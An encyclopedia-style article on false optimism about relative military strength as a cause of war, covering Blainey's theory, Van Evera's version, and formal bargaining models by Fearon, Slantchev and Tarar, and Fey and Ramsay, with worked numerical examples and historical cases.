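# False optimism about relative military strength as a cause of war

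## The claim that wars start from disagreement about strength

False optimism is a belief that a war will go better, or cost less, than the facts available in hindsight justify. Governments often hold such a belief on the eve of fighting, and often on both sides at once. When both expect to win, at least one of them is wrong. The best-known theory that starts from this observation is set out in *The Causes of War* (1973; fourth edition 2025) by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. He holds that wars usually begin because two governments disagree about their relative strength (how likely each side is to win, and at what cost, given forces, allies, resources and will), and usually end once the fighting has brought them to agree about it.

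### War as a dispute about measurement

Blainey began studying the causes of war in the late 1960s, when he was a professor of economic history at the University of Melbourne. His students were arguing about Vietnam and wanted him to lecture on the subject. According to Rationale Magazine's *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace*, he agreed on condition that they could discuss every war except that one. He tested the existing explanations against the historical record and rejected some that had convinced him at first. Kirkus Reviews (1973), reviewing the first edition, described a survey of every international war since 1700, large and small, that used examples and counter-examples, and expected the method to be criticized. Such criticism is fair, because examples and counter-examples are not a statistical test, and a historian with three centuries of wars to choose from can find one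 to support most claims.

One explanation Blainey rejected was that rulers start foreign wars to distract their subjects from trouble at home. According to *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the fourth edition, Blainey reasoned that disunity at home makes leaders less optimistic about a war and so less inclined to choose one. Blainey also denied that wars happen by accident. He thought the unintended parts were the war's length, its bloodiness and the leaders' own defeat.

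Geoffrey Blainey compared diplomacy to trade to explain how a disagreement about strength turns into fighting. Sharon (1996), in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War*, a monograph for the US Army's staff college, sets out the comparison. Each government has something like a buying price and a selling price for whatever is in dispute, and it bases them on what it thinks it could get by force. If each thinks itself the stronger, each may ask for more than the other will give, and the deal fails however badly both need it. Later theorists would say that their estimates may leave no bargaining range, meaning no peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

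Fighting then tests the estimates. Blainey called war "a dispute about measurements" and thought that people can measure the distribution of power with some objectivity only when a war ends. The test can be slow. Sharon points out that in the Second World War there was little agreement inside Germany or Japan about when the war was lost.

In a passage that Sharon quotes, Blainey allows that a government may refuse to yield for a reason other than strength, which is that yielding would weaken its hold on its own country. Such a government might fight even if it expected to lose, so agreement about relative strength would not stop it.

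### How leaders judge their strength

Blainey names seven things that go into a government's estimate of its own strength, whether or not its leaders are aware of using them:

- military strength, and the ability to bring it to bear where the war will take place;
- what outside governments will do if war breaks out;
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country;
- how well people remember, or how far they have forgotten, what war is like;
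- prosperity, and whether the economy can carry the kind of war that leaders have in mind;
- nationalism and ideology;
- the personality and mental qualities of the leaders who weigh all this.

Only some of the items on the list can be counted. Some affect leaders' estimates of strength but not the strength itself. For example, the leaders of a country that has forgotten its last war may rate its chances higher, even though it has no more divisions than before. According to *Blainey's "The causes of war"* (Ned K., 2026), a review on a communist blog, the fourth edition adds an eighth item, intelligence and counterintelligence. The addition fits the theory well, since governments use spying to correct their estimates of rivals and counterintelligence to stop rivals from doing the same.

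Sharon's case, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, shows how misjudging one item can lead to war. Saddam Hussein had a large army that had fought for eight years, and Western governments had supported him against Iran. In July the American ambassador told him that the United States took no position in regional conflicts, although it had sent forces to the United Arab Emirates only days before. He apparently concluded that the West would stay out of his quarrel with Kuwait, invaded, and ended up at war with an American-led coalition. His mistake was about what outsiders would do, not about Iraq's strength against Kuwait. Sharon set out to show that Blainey's theory explains this war, so his finding is weak confirmation, but the case illustrates the mechanism clearly.

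### Why an even balance worried Blainey

Blainey concluded from his survey that a clear preponderance of power on one side tended to promote peace, contrary to an old view among writers on diplomacy that an even balance does. When both governments can see which of them is stronger, the weaker one makes concessions. According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, they can then settle even disputes that touch their central interests. When the two are close in strength, each can find reasons to think itself stronger, and neither concedes.

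A decisive victory also leaves both sides clear about their relative strength. Lehmann cites the long general peace in Europe after France's defeat in 1815 and the aversion to war in Germany and Japan since 1945. He contrasts both with the two decades between Germany's less decisive defeat in 1918 and the next world war. These are only a few cases, and the peace since 1945 has many other possible causes. According to Kirkus Reviews, Blainey holds that even this kind of peace probably lasts no longer than a generation.

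The claim that clear superiority keeps the peace depends on what counts as "clear". The coalition of 1991 was far stronger than Iraq, but its superiority did not prevent war, because Saddam either did not see it or doubted that the coalition would use it. After any war between unequal powers, a defender of the theory can say that the superiority was not clear enough, but that reply cannot be tested without independent evidence of what the leaders believed beforehand.

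Blainey thought an even balance was dangerous only in some cases. In a passage that the Hoover Institution quotes, he argued that war is unlikely if neither side is confident of victory, or if both expect victory only after long fighting. He thought that heavily armed superpowers would probably stay at peace as long as none of them believed it could win. An even balance leaves open who is stronger, so whether war follows depends on whether leaders are hopeful or afraid.

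When one side's clear superiority keeps the peace, the weaker side makes the concessions. Blainey thinks blame is pointless because every war needs the consent of two parties. The Hoover Institution's reviewer, who admires the book, objects that a strong power is not entitled to whatever it demands from a weak one.

The 2025 edition covers the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Blainey keeps his old finding that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism". Lehmann's example is Vladimir Putin, who called the 2022 invasion a special military operation, which Lehmann takes to mean that it would be over in weeks. Blainey also writes that general wars have usually begun as wars between two nations, and that wars that stayed confined to two nations mostly took place at the geographical fringes of world power. Lehmann observes that neither Ukraine nor Gaza is at the fringes. Blainey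 closes the new preface by asking whether a third world war is still a greater danger than climate change, but he does not predict one. Harvey reports in *Politicians could learn a thing or two from listening to Australian historian* that Blainey said on a visit to Perth that he was inclined to think the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East was not a prelude to a world war, "but one can't be sure".

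### Van Evera's version

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), included Blainey's idea as one of several causes in his book *Causes of War* (1999). According to the MIT Security Studies Program's summary of the book, he names five conditions that raise the risk of war between states: false optimism about the outcome; an advantage to the side that strikes first; fluctuations in relative power, which open "windows" of temporary advantage or weakness; resources that let a conqueror use one conquest to make the next; and circumstances that make conquest easy.

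Van Evera thinks that four of the five causes are rare in the modern world, though governments often believe they are present and go to war because of that belief. False optimism is the only one he finds to be actually common. In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he calls real first-move advantages "very rare" and says that governments often perceive windows but real ones are rare.

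The comparison is somewhat uneven. A first-move advantage is a fact about weapons and geography, which a government can judge rightly or wrongly, while false optimism is itself an error and exists whenever a government makes it. Saying that only false optimism is common in reality therefore comes close to saying that governments often misjudge wars. The errors also overlap, because a general staff that wrongly believes the first blow will decide the war will also be wrong about its chances of winning.

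Van Evera divides false optimism into illusions of victory and illusions of cheap war, and each has its own part of a chapter in the table of contents listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. In his lecture notes, he sorts false hopes of victory by what leaders misjudged. Hitler misjudged relative power when he attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, Japan's leaders misjudged American will that same year, and North Korea's leaders misjudged which side would have allies in 1950.

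An illusion of cheap war is an underestimate of a war's cost. Lehmann retells Blainey's example of Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker. In a six-volume treatise of 1897–98, Bloch argued that rapid and accurate gunfire would drive soldiers into trenches along enormous fronts, and that the next great war would be "long and murderous". Most military experts expected industrial wars to be short, and the policy makers of 1914 ignored him.

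Van Evera's version covers more than Blainey's formula because it includes this second kind of illusion, the belief that a war will be short. Two governments can both expect a short war without contradicting each other, since a war can be short for both sides but cannot be won by both. Blainey knew that leaders misjudge how long wars will last, but "disagreement about strength" does not describe a mistake that both sides share.

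Some recent evidence gives more support to the claim that leaders are too optimistic than to the claim that wars start from disagreement about strength. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examined 88 wars and interventions since 1945, which he considers nearly all the significant ones, and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Using an older data set that starts in 1648, he reports that states that started wars won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. Yet he finds little support for the view that disagreements about the balance of power cause wars. Weaker parties started a significant share of them, and in many cases he sees no sign that the initiator tried to assess the balance. Leaders often ignored available information that would have corrected their mistakes.

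The win rate alone does not prove optimism, because a leader who put his chances at one in two and thought the prize worth the gamble would also lose half his wars. And because somebody used force in all 88 cases, they can't show whether miscalculation is any rarer in crises that end quietly. But if Lebow has read his cases correctly, only some wars fit the account in which two governments each measure their relative strength carefully and get different answers. He also notes that miscalculation can keep the peace when leaders overrate an enemy and hold back. Van Evera accepts this in *What Were They Thinking?* and adds that false pessimism about a state's ability to defend itself can also cause wars.

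### Four terms and an invented case

False optimism is easy to confuse with three related ideas. Suppose that Norland and Sudland both claim a stretch of coast, and that an observer who knew everything about both countries would give Norland a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it and Sudland 40. Norland's ministers put their own chances at 75 per cent, and Sudland's ministers put theirs at 55. Both governments are falsely optimistic, since each rates its chances above what the facts justify. There is also mutual optimism between them, which means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent, in this case 130.

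The two governments went wrong for different reasons. Norland has secretly bought long-range missiles. The missiles are private information, meaning that one government knows about them and its rival does not. Sudland's ministers counted everything they could see, and 55 per cent was a sound estimate on that evidence. Norland's ministers know about the missiles and have good intelligence on Sudland. Their evidence supports an estimate of 60 per cent, but they say 75 because they think too highly of their army and their own judgement. This is overconfidence, a psychological tendency to rate one's abilities, prospects or judgements more highly than the evidence supports. It is related to the common biases that psychologists call positive illusions.

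Sudland's ministers, then, were mistaken but not irrational. More cautious ministers might have made some allowance for weapons they could not see, but they would have had to guess how much. Secret alliances can cause the same kind of error, because a government that does not know its enemy has an ally will overrate its own chances of winning. The Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a statistical study of such alliances, which tested for mutual optimism using the sum of the two sides' expected chances of victory.

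Mutual optimism can also arise when only one side is wrong. If Norland's ministers corrected their estimate to 60 per cent, the total would still be 115, and Sudland might still refuse terms that it would accept if it knew about the missiles. Van Evera's version of the hypothesis, that losers who could foresee their defeat would not fight, requires only the loser to be mistaken. But one government's false optimism does not always produce mutual optimism. If Sudland's ministers had put their chances at 20 per cent, the total would have been only 95, even with Norland's inflated 75, and Sudland would probably have given way.

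The sum of the two estimates also misses false optimism about how long and destructive a war will be. Two governments might correctly put their chances of winning at 60 and 40 per cent, yet both expect a six-week war that then lasts three years. They would not be mutually optimistic about winning, but both would be falsely optimistic about the war's length. The outcome of a war does not show who was falsely optimistic beforehand, because a country with a 60 per cent chance of winning will lose four times in ten even if everyone judged the odds correctly.

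## How conflicting estimates prevent a settlement

Blainey's comparison of diplomacy with trade can be made exact by putting a number on the least each government would accept. Later theorists build on the version in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asked why wars happen at all, given that they kill people and destroy property. Both sides would have done better to reach the same result without fighting, and leaders know this beforehand. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two governments did not agree on something both would have preferred, as well as why each thought fighting worth the risk.

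Fearon illustrates this with two players who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both players that much.

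### The condition for a settlement

Norland (A) and Sudland (B) both claim the coast, which is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A believes it would win with probability p_A, and B believes it would win with probability p_B. Fighting would also cause losses of c_A for A and c_B for B, measured on the same scale as the value of the coast, so a loss of 0.1 is as bad as losing a tenth of the coast. The same casualties therefore count as a smaller loss for a government that wants the coast more.

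A expects p_A − c_A from a war, and accepts a share x of the coast only if x is at least that large. B gets the rest, 1 − x, and accepts only if this is at least p_B − c_B. In other words, the most that B will leave to A is 1 − p_B + c_B. A settlement exists if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

p_A − c_A ≤ 1 − p_B + c_B

Moving the terms around gives

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B

Each side estimates its own chance of winning, and the two estimates together may exceed 100 per cent. Mutual optimism rules out a settlement only when this excess is larger than the total cost of the war. Writers differ in how they use the term. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) reserves "mutual optimism" for estimates so high that they leave no bargaining range.

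When the two sides agree about their chances, the left side is zero and the bargaining range is as wide as the total cost of fighting. Slantchev points out that even a state that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were certain to win at a cost of 0.1, it would accept 0.9 of the coast to avoid fighting, so B could keep up to 0.1.

The derivation assumes that the governments care only about the average result of the gamble and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thinks neither assumption weakens the argument much. Leaders who dislike gambling would settle for somewhat less than a war's average result, which widens the range of settlements both sides would accept. Payments and concessions on other issues can make up for a prize that is hard to divide. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The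 Franco-Prussian War, however, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which would have been hard to share. Fearon attributes such cases mostly to domestic politics rather than to the nature of the prize.

### Three examples

The table applies the condition to three situations: the two sides' estimates agree, both sides are optimistic, or only B is mistaken. The third has two rows because the size of B's mistake matters. In every row, A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1.

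| Situation | p_A | p_B | Least A accepts | Most B leaves to A | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Both too optimistic | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | none |
| Only B wrong | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Only B wrong, by more | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 | none |

In the second row, the excess of 0.30 is larger than the total cost of 0.20. A insists on at least 0.65 of the coast and B will leave A no more than 0.55, so even skilled diplomats cannot find a division that both will accept.

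In the third row, B rates its chances 15 points too high, but a settlement is still possible. B benefits from its error, because A can now get at most 0.55 when it might otherwise have got 0.70. A government that slightly overrates itself may therefore do well in negotiations, and its leaders may conclude that their estimate was right. In the last row, B's error is larger and no settlement is acceptable to both sides.

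The same condition determines when a war ends. In *How a War Ends*, Wittman (1979) argued that fighting continues unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off. Suppose that A's and B's estimates start at 0.75 and 0.55, and fall to 0.65 and 0.50 after a year of fighting. They still add up to 1.15, but A would now accept 0.55 of the coast and B would leave A 0.60. By this arithmetic, the two sides can settle before they reach the full agreement about strength that Blainey described, once their remaining disagreement is worth less than what they would lose by fighting on.

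Slantchev shows that the excess depends both on how far the governments disagree and on how much the disputed fact matters. Suppose A has a new weapon that both sides know about but nobody has tried in battle. A has a 0.9 chance of winning if the weapon works and a 0.5 chance if it fails. A's generals are 90 per cent sure it works, while B's generals put the probability at 30 per cent. A therefore rates its chance of winning at 0.86, and B rates its own at 0.38. The excess is 0.24, which is the gap of 0.6 between their beliefs about the weapon multiplied by the 0.4 that a working weapon would add to A's chances. That is more than the total cost of 0.20, so they cannot settle. If the weapon could raise A's chances only from 0.5 to 0.6, the same disagreement would produce an excess of 0.06, well below the total cost, and they could settle.

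### Underrating the cost

In the model, Van Evera's illusion of cheap war narrows the range of possible settlements even when the two sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose A and B agree that these are 0.6 and 0.4, but each expects the war to cost it only 0.02, when the real figure is 0.1. The least A will accept rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and the most B will concede falls from 0.70 to 0.62. The range therefore shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

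In this model, underestimating the costs of war cannot by itself rule out a settlement, as long as each side still expects some cost. If both governments agree that the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, and war would cost each of them only a thousandth of the coast's value, both would still be slightly better off dividing the coast in that proportion than fighting for all of it. But low expected costs leave very little room for disagreement about who would win. If the two governments' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.05, the excess of 0.05 is well below the real total cost of 0.20, but it is more than the 0.04 they expect, so they would find no division that both prefer to war.

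In Wittman's model, a reduction in hostilities can make a settlement less likely and so prolong the war, perhaps because both sides have less to gain from stopping when the fighting does them less harm.

### Why governments do not compare notes

If a disagreement about relative strength prevents a deal that both sides would like, they have good reason to resolve it. Fearon asked why they do not.

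Fearon distinguished three ways in which governments might reach conflicting estimates. Leaders may let their feelings bias their estimates, for instance by believing nationalist talk about the courage of their soldiers. Fearon notes that Blainey explained optimism largely by such moods. War is also complicated, and analysts with the same evidence may reach different conclusions. Finally, each government may have private information. A theorist who assumes that governments are fully rational can use only this last explanation, because rational people with the same information hold the same beliefs if, as is usually assumed, they share a common prior.

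Private information does not explain a war on its own. Each government knows that its rival has secrets, and should distrust any estimate made without them. If both shared what they knew, they would reach the same estimate, and whenever they agree on an estimate there are settlements that both prefer to war. Fearon argued that they withhold information because each wants good terms as well as peace. A weak government that admits its weakness will get worse terms, so it exaggerates its strength. A strong one may hide its strength so that its rival cannot prepare against it, and a government that is willing to fight may hide that so it does not look like the aggressor.

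Fearon finds two explanations for war between rational governments convincing. One is private information combined with these incentives to mislead. The other is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater strength later.

### The gamble on a weak opponent

A simple example shows how a government can knowingly risk war when it does not know how strong its rival is. Suppose government A faces a rival, B, that is either weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.6 chance. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting leaves each side worse off by 0.1, whoever wins. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

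A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war and will accept any offer of at least that much. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A therefore has two offers worth considering:

- If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5.
- If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B fights, which leaves A with a 0.4 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, worth 0.3. On average A gets (0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

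The low offer is worth more to A, so A makes it, and war follows half the time. Theorists call this the risk-return trade-off because A accepts a higher risk of war in return for better terms if peace holds.

A has reasoned correctly from its evidence, which puts its overall chance of winning halfway between 0.7 and 0.4, at 0.55. If B is in fact strong, A's estimate is too high, and adding B's estimate of 0.6 gives 1.15. Both sides are then optimistic, but the excess of 0.15 is less than the total cost of 0.20, so a settlement exists. A expects only 0.45 from a war with a B of unknown strength, and an even split would satisfy both. They fight because A tried to get more than half. The model's condition shows whether an acceptable deal exists, but two governments can still fail to reach it.

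In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar show that A will gamble on the low offer if it thinks the probability that B is strong is no higher than d ÷ (d + c), where d is the difference between the strong and the weak B's chances of winning and c is the total cost of war. Here the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so A, who puts the probability at 0.5, gambles. If war cost each side 0.25, the threshold would fall below 0.4 and A would make the safe offer. If war cost each side only 0.02, the threshold would rise to about 0.88, and A would make the low offer even if it thought B was probably strong. Underestimating the cost of war therefore cannot eliminate the bargaining range when the two sides agree about their chances, but it can make a government that is unsure of its rival's strength more willing to risk war.

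Letting A make a second offer would not necessarily prevent war. If only a strong B refused 0.2, A would learn from the refusal that B is strong and would gladly offer 0.5. But a weak B that expected a better offer to follow would also refuse the first one, so A would learn nothing from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar add that the case for a second offer also assumes there are only two kinds of opponent. In their example with three, A may still think after one refusal that B is only moderately strong, and would choose to gamble again if it had a second offer to make.

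A can face the same gamble when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose they put A's chances at 0.6 and B's at 0.4, but A does not know how much B cares about the coast, so it does not know whether B would count its losses in a war as 0.05 or 0.35. A can safely demand 0.65, or it can demand 0.95 and risk a war. If 0.05 and 0.35 are equally likely, the bigger demand is worth 0.725 on average, so A makes it. Fearon concludes from cases like this that Blainey was wrong to treat disagreement about relative strength as necessary for war. This criticism depends partly on how strength is defined. Fearon uses it to mean only the chance of victory. If it also includes the losses each side would suffer in winning, then A could be wrong about strength by misjudging B's likely losses, though not by misjudging how much B wants the coast.

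### Talk and costly signals

In the earlier example, where B is either weak or strong, a strong B could announce its strength at the start. But a weak B would also claim to be strong, because A would raise its offer from 0.2 to 0.5 if it believed the claim. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement. Fearon proved the point for a more general model, in which A is unsure of B's costs of fighting. As long as B loses nothing by making a statement and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same. Economists call statements like B's cheap talk.

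His example is July 1914. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia would give such a warning whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

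Diplomats can sometimes learn from words alone, even words spoken in private. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) describes an 1859 dispute in which Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm. Under a proposed compromise, Austria would have pulled its own troops back from the border in return. Austria refused, and the British ambassador, who heard this through private channels, concluded that there was almost no hope it would give way. The refusal was informative because a government content with the compromise would have risked losing it by holding out for more, whereas a weak B loses nothing by claiming to be strong. Fearon himself makes an exception for governments that deal with each other often enough to care about their reputation for honesty.

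Otherwise a government that wants its rival to believe it has to do something that a weaker or less determined government would not copy. Fearon lists five common methods:

- building weapons;
- mobilising troops;
- signing alliances;
- supporting troops abroad;
- making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break at home.

Slantchev mentions military exercises, which would publicly reveal poor training, and open debates about the military budget, which would expose any division over the policy.

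Many of these signals work because they are dangerous. Mobilising shows resolve when it creates a real risk of war, since a government that is ready to fight fears that risk less than one that is bluffing. Fearon concludes that costly signals will not in general remove the danger of miscalculation and can increase it. In 1914 leaders also believed that whoever struck first would have a large advantage. This belief narrowed the range of deals that either side could trust, so only a few such signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

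A government can lose some military advantages by revealing them. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. These probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so there was room for a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would equal at least about half the value of the prize. Much of the gap came from information that only Japan had. It had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians, confident of their superiority, had made no real concessions. They had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops,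 and Japan would have lost the advantage of attacking first if it had explained how it meant to win.

Slantchev sees the same choice in Korea in 1950. China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into position in secret, because American aircraft could have destroyed them if China had displayed them as a warning. The Americans took the lack of visible preparations as a sign of weakness and advanced into the north.

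### How much depends on the way they bargain

The gamble in the example arises because A makes only one offer, and B must accept it or fight. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that in many crisis models rejecting the first offer leads straight to war, which makes the risk-return trade-off look inevitable. In their own model, the state that receives the offer can make a counteroffer, and in some equilibria war never occurs.

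Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any procedure, including mediation and long exchanges of offers, could guarantee peace when either state can always reject the result and fight. They found that the answer depends on what the governments are unsure about. If both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and are unsure only about each other's costs, they can divide the coast 0.6 to 0.4. Each prefers this split to a costly war at the same odds, whatever its costs, so neither has to reveal them. But a government that cares a great deal about the coast gets no more than an indifferent one would. Fey and Ramsay show that when the uncertainty is about costs, more determined states can expect to do better only where there is some risk of war.

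Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. In the example with a weak or strong B, a procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a strong B at least 0.5. It would also have to give a weak B as much on average, because a weak B could always behave like a strong one. A expects only 0.45 from a war with an unknown B, so a mediator who proposed an even split could satisfy everyone. But suppose that each side loses only 0.05 by fighting, instead of 0.1. A strong B now needs 0.55 and A needs 0.50, which adds up to 1.05, more than the whole coast. No procedure could then guarantee peace unless an outsider added the missing 0.05. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a rich third country could pay for peace in this way.

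Their result gives some support to Blainey's emphasis on strength. When the likely losses from war are small compared with the prize, ignorance about who would win creates a danger of war that diplomacy cannot completely remove. The result applies only to rational governments, though, and Fearon doubted that private information explains most real disagreements about strength. If it did, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders think the rival stronger than they had supposed, and diplomatic records should show them lowering their estimates of their own chances of victory. He knew of no clear instance in any crisis, although leaders very often changed their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. He thought the limits of human reasoning might matter more than private information about military strength. Fey and Ramsay went further in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), arguing that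 mutual optimism could not cause a war between rational governments.

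## Whether two rational governments can both expect to win

A government that expects to win a war should ask why its rival is willing to fight. The rival may be mistaken, but it may also know something the government doesn't. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay argue that a rational government will treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence that it has underrated the rival or overrated itself. If both governments reason this way, both lower their estimates of their chances, and at least one of them prefers to settle. The argument adapts the no-trade theorem, an older result from economics, which holds that two rational investors cannot both knowingly expect to gain from the same bet on a risky asset.

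### How the optimism unravels

Suppose Norland and Sudland each have a randomly drawn strength between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Each government knows its own strength but not its rival's. If they fight, the stronger side wins a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Either government can insist on an even split instead, so they fight only if both choose to.

A government of strength 70 has a 0.7 chance of being stronger than a rival it knows nothing about. War then seems worth 0.6, more than half the prize. By this reasoning, any government above 60 would fight. If governments of strength 70 and 80 met, their estimated chances of being the stronger side would add up to 1.5.

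But the war will happen only if the rival chooses it too. If only rivals above 60 do so, the government at 70 should compare itself only with them, and it is stronger than just a quarter of them. To have the 0.6 chance that makes fighting worthwhile, it would need a strength of at least 84. Its rival can work this out as well, so only governments above 84 remain willing. Against those, a government needs at least 93.6, and at the next step about 97.4. Each step removes 60 per cent of the governments still willing to fight, until none are left. Even a government at 99 ends up with an even split, because no rival it could beat would agree to fight it.

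Fey and Ramsay illustrate the same reasoning with two people who each look at their own die and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one.

### The proof and its assumptions

The general proof does not need these steps. Consider all the situations in which war breaks out. On average across them, each side's chance of winning must be at least as large as the share it could have had by settling plus its cost of fighting. Writing p for the chance of winning, r for the share in a settlement and c for the cost, all averaged over those situations:

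p_A ≥ r_A + c_A and p_B ≥ r_B + c_B

The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares. Adding the two conditions therefore gives 1 ≥ 1 + c_A + c_B, which is impossible if war costs anything. In the example, each side needs an average chance of 0.6, which they cannot both have.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- War needs the consent of both governments, and either can have a settlement instead.
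- The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the two sides really are, but not on how they behave in the crisis.
- The governments share a common prior, so only private information makes their estimates differ.
- Both know when they are about to fight, and they draw every conclusion that this knowledge allows.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, describe these conditions as a thought experiment to isolate one cause, not as a realistic model of a crisis. If war needs the consent of both sides, a single government that isn't optimistic can prevent it, so any war would have to come from optimism on both sides. They found that no war could occur under these conditions. In other words, if two rational governments know they are about to fight and have a hot line, at least one will want to call with an offer the other would accept.

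### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that either government can impose peace. In their example, neither side is uncertain about anything. Two evenly matched states would each lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The only settlement available gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A can choose to negotiate, and B has to take its 0.2. Optimism has nothing to do with this peace. The government at 99 in the earlier example is in a similar position, because it would win almost any war but cannot start one.

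Slantchev and Tarar's *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* (2010) argues that if states could impose peace alone, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

Slantchev and Tarar also question how much a willingness to fight reveals. They imagine two players who agree to a trade, or start a war, by shaking hands. A trader who holds out his hand shows that he thinks the trade favours him, since a trader with poor prospects gains nothing by offering it. In a crisis, a weak government may also hold out its hand, hoping that its rival will make concessions rather than shake hands. The rival therefore learns little from the gesture unless it carries a real risk of war. This weakens the unravelling argument, which depends on inferring a rival's strength from its willingness to fight.

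The second assumption, that behaviour in the crisis does not affect the terms, also matters. The appendix shows that war can return even when either side can impose peace, if a government gets slightly better terms by holding out until its rival gives way. Suppose A can secure 0.5 by negotiating at once, or 0.6 if it stands firm and a weak B gives way. A strong B would also stand firm, leading to a war worth only 0.2 to A. A does better to stand firm, and risk a war it could have avoided, whenever it puts the chance of a strong B below one in four.

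Fey and Ramsay deliberately excluded such cases. They describe a crisis in which both governments know everything and still fight, because a government that stands firm alone gets the whole prize. They attribute that war to posturing. That explanation is fair for their example, but in the appendix's case, A stands firm only because it thinks B is probably weak, so A's optimism is part of the cause.

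### If either side can attack

The random-strength example gives the opposite result if either government can start a war alone, so that the even split survives only if both accept it. At first, a government of strength 50 prefers the split, because war against an unknown rival is worth only 0.4 to it. But rivals above 60 will attack whatever it does, so its choice matters only against rivals below 60. It would beat five-sixths of those, so it attacks. By the same reasoning, every government above 36 attacks, then every government above 21.6, and eventually all of them do.

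Both versions have the same information and costs, yet one rule always produces peace and the other always produces war. War always occurs under the second rule partly because the settlement is fixed at an even split. A strong government that could bargain for a larger share might not attack.

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) study crises of this kind in general. They call a government optimistic if its own information, taken alone, makes war look better than the settlement. In one of their examples, each country is equally likely to have poison gas, gas masks or neither, and does not know which its rival has. The settlement is again an even split. The table shows a country's chances of winning, and what it does if fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

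| The country has | Against gas | Against masks | Against neither | Average chance | Outlook | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | optimistic | yes |
| Masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | optimistic | no |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | pessimistic | no |

In this example, mutual optimism is neither sufficient nor necessary for war. Two countries with masks are both optimistic, but they stay at peace. Each is optimistic because it would do well against a country with gas. But a country with gas will attack anyway, so choosing to attack makes a difference only against other rivals, where an even chance of winning does not justify the losses from fighting. A country with gas attacks one that has neither gas nor masks, even though the victim is pessimistic.

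Better intelligence can make war more likely. Suppose one country learns exactly what its rival has. If the informed country has gas, it will no longer attack a rival with masks. A rival with masks can then exploit its advantage over gas users only by attacking first, so it attacks without knowing whether the other country has gas or masks. If both have masks, they go to war when they would otherwise have stayed at peace. Fey and Ramsay show more generally that if both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information leads to war.

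They also construct a war between two pessimists. Some countries have a weakness that others could exploit, but fighting causes enough losses that no country expects to gain from attacking an unknown rival. If everyone else stays peaceful, no country has a reason to attack. But if a country expects every rival without the weakness to attack, its own decision affects whether there is a war only when the rival is vulnerable, and it gains by attacking a vulnerable rival. War then breaks out in eight of nine pairings. Peace is equally consistent with the countries' interests, so the example shows only that pessimism does not guarantee peace.

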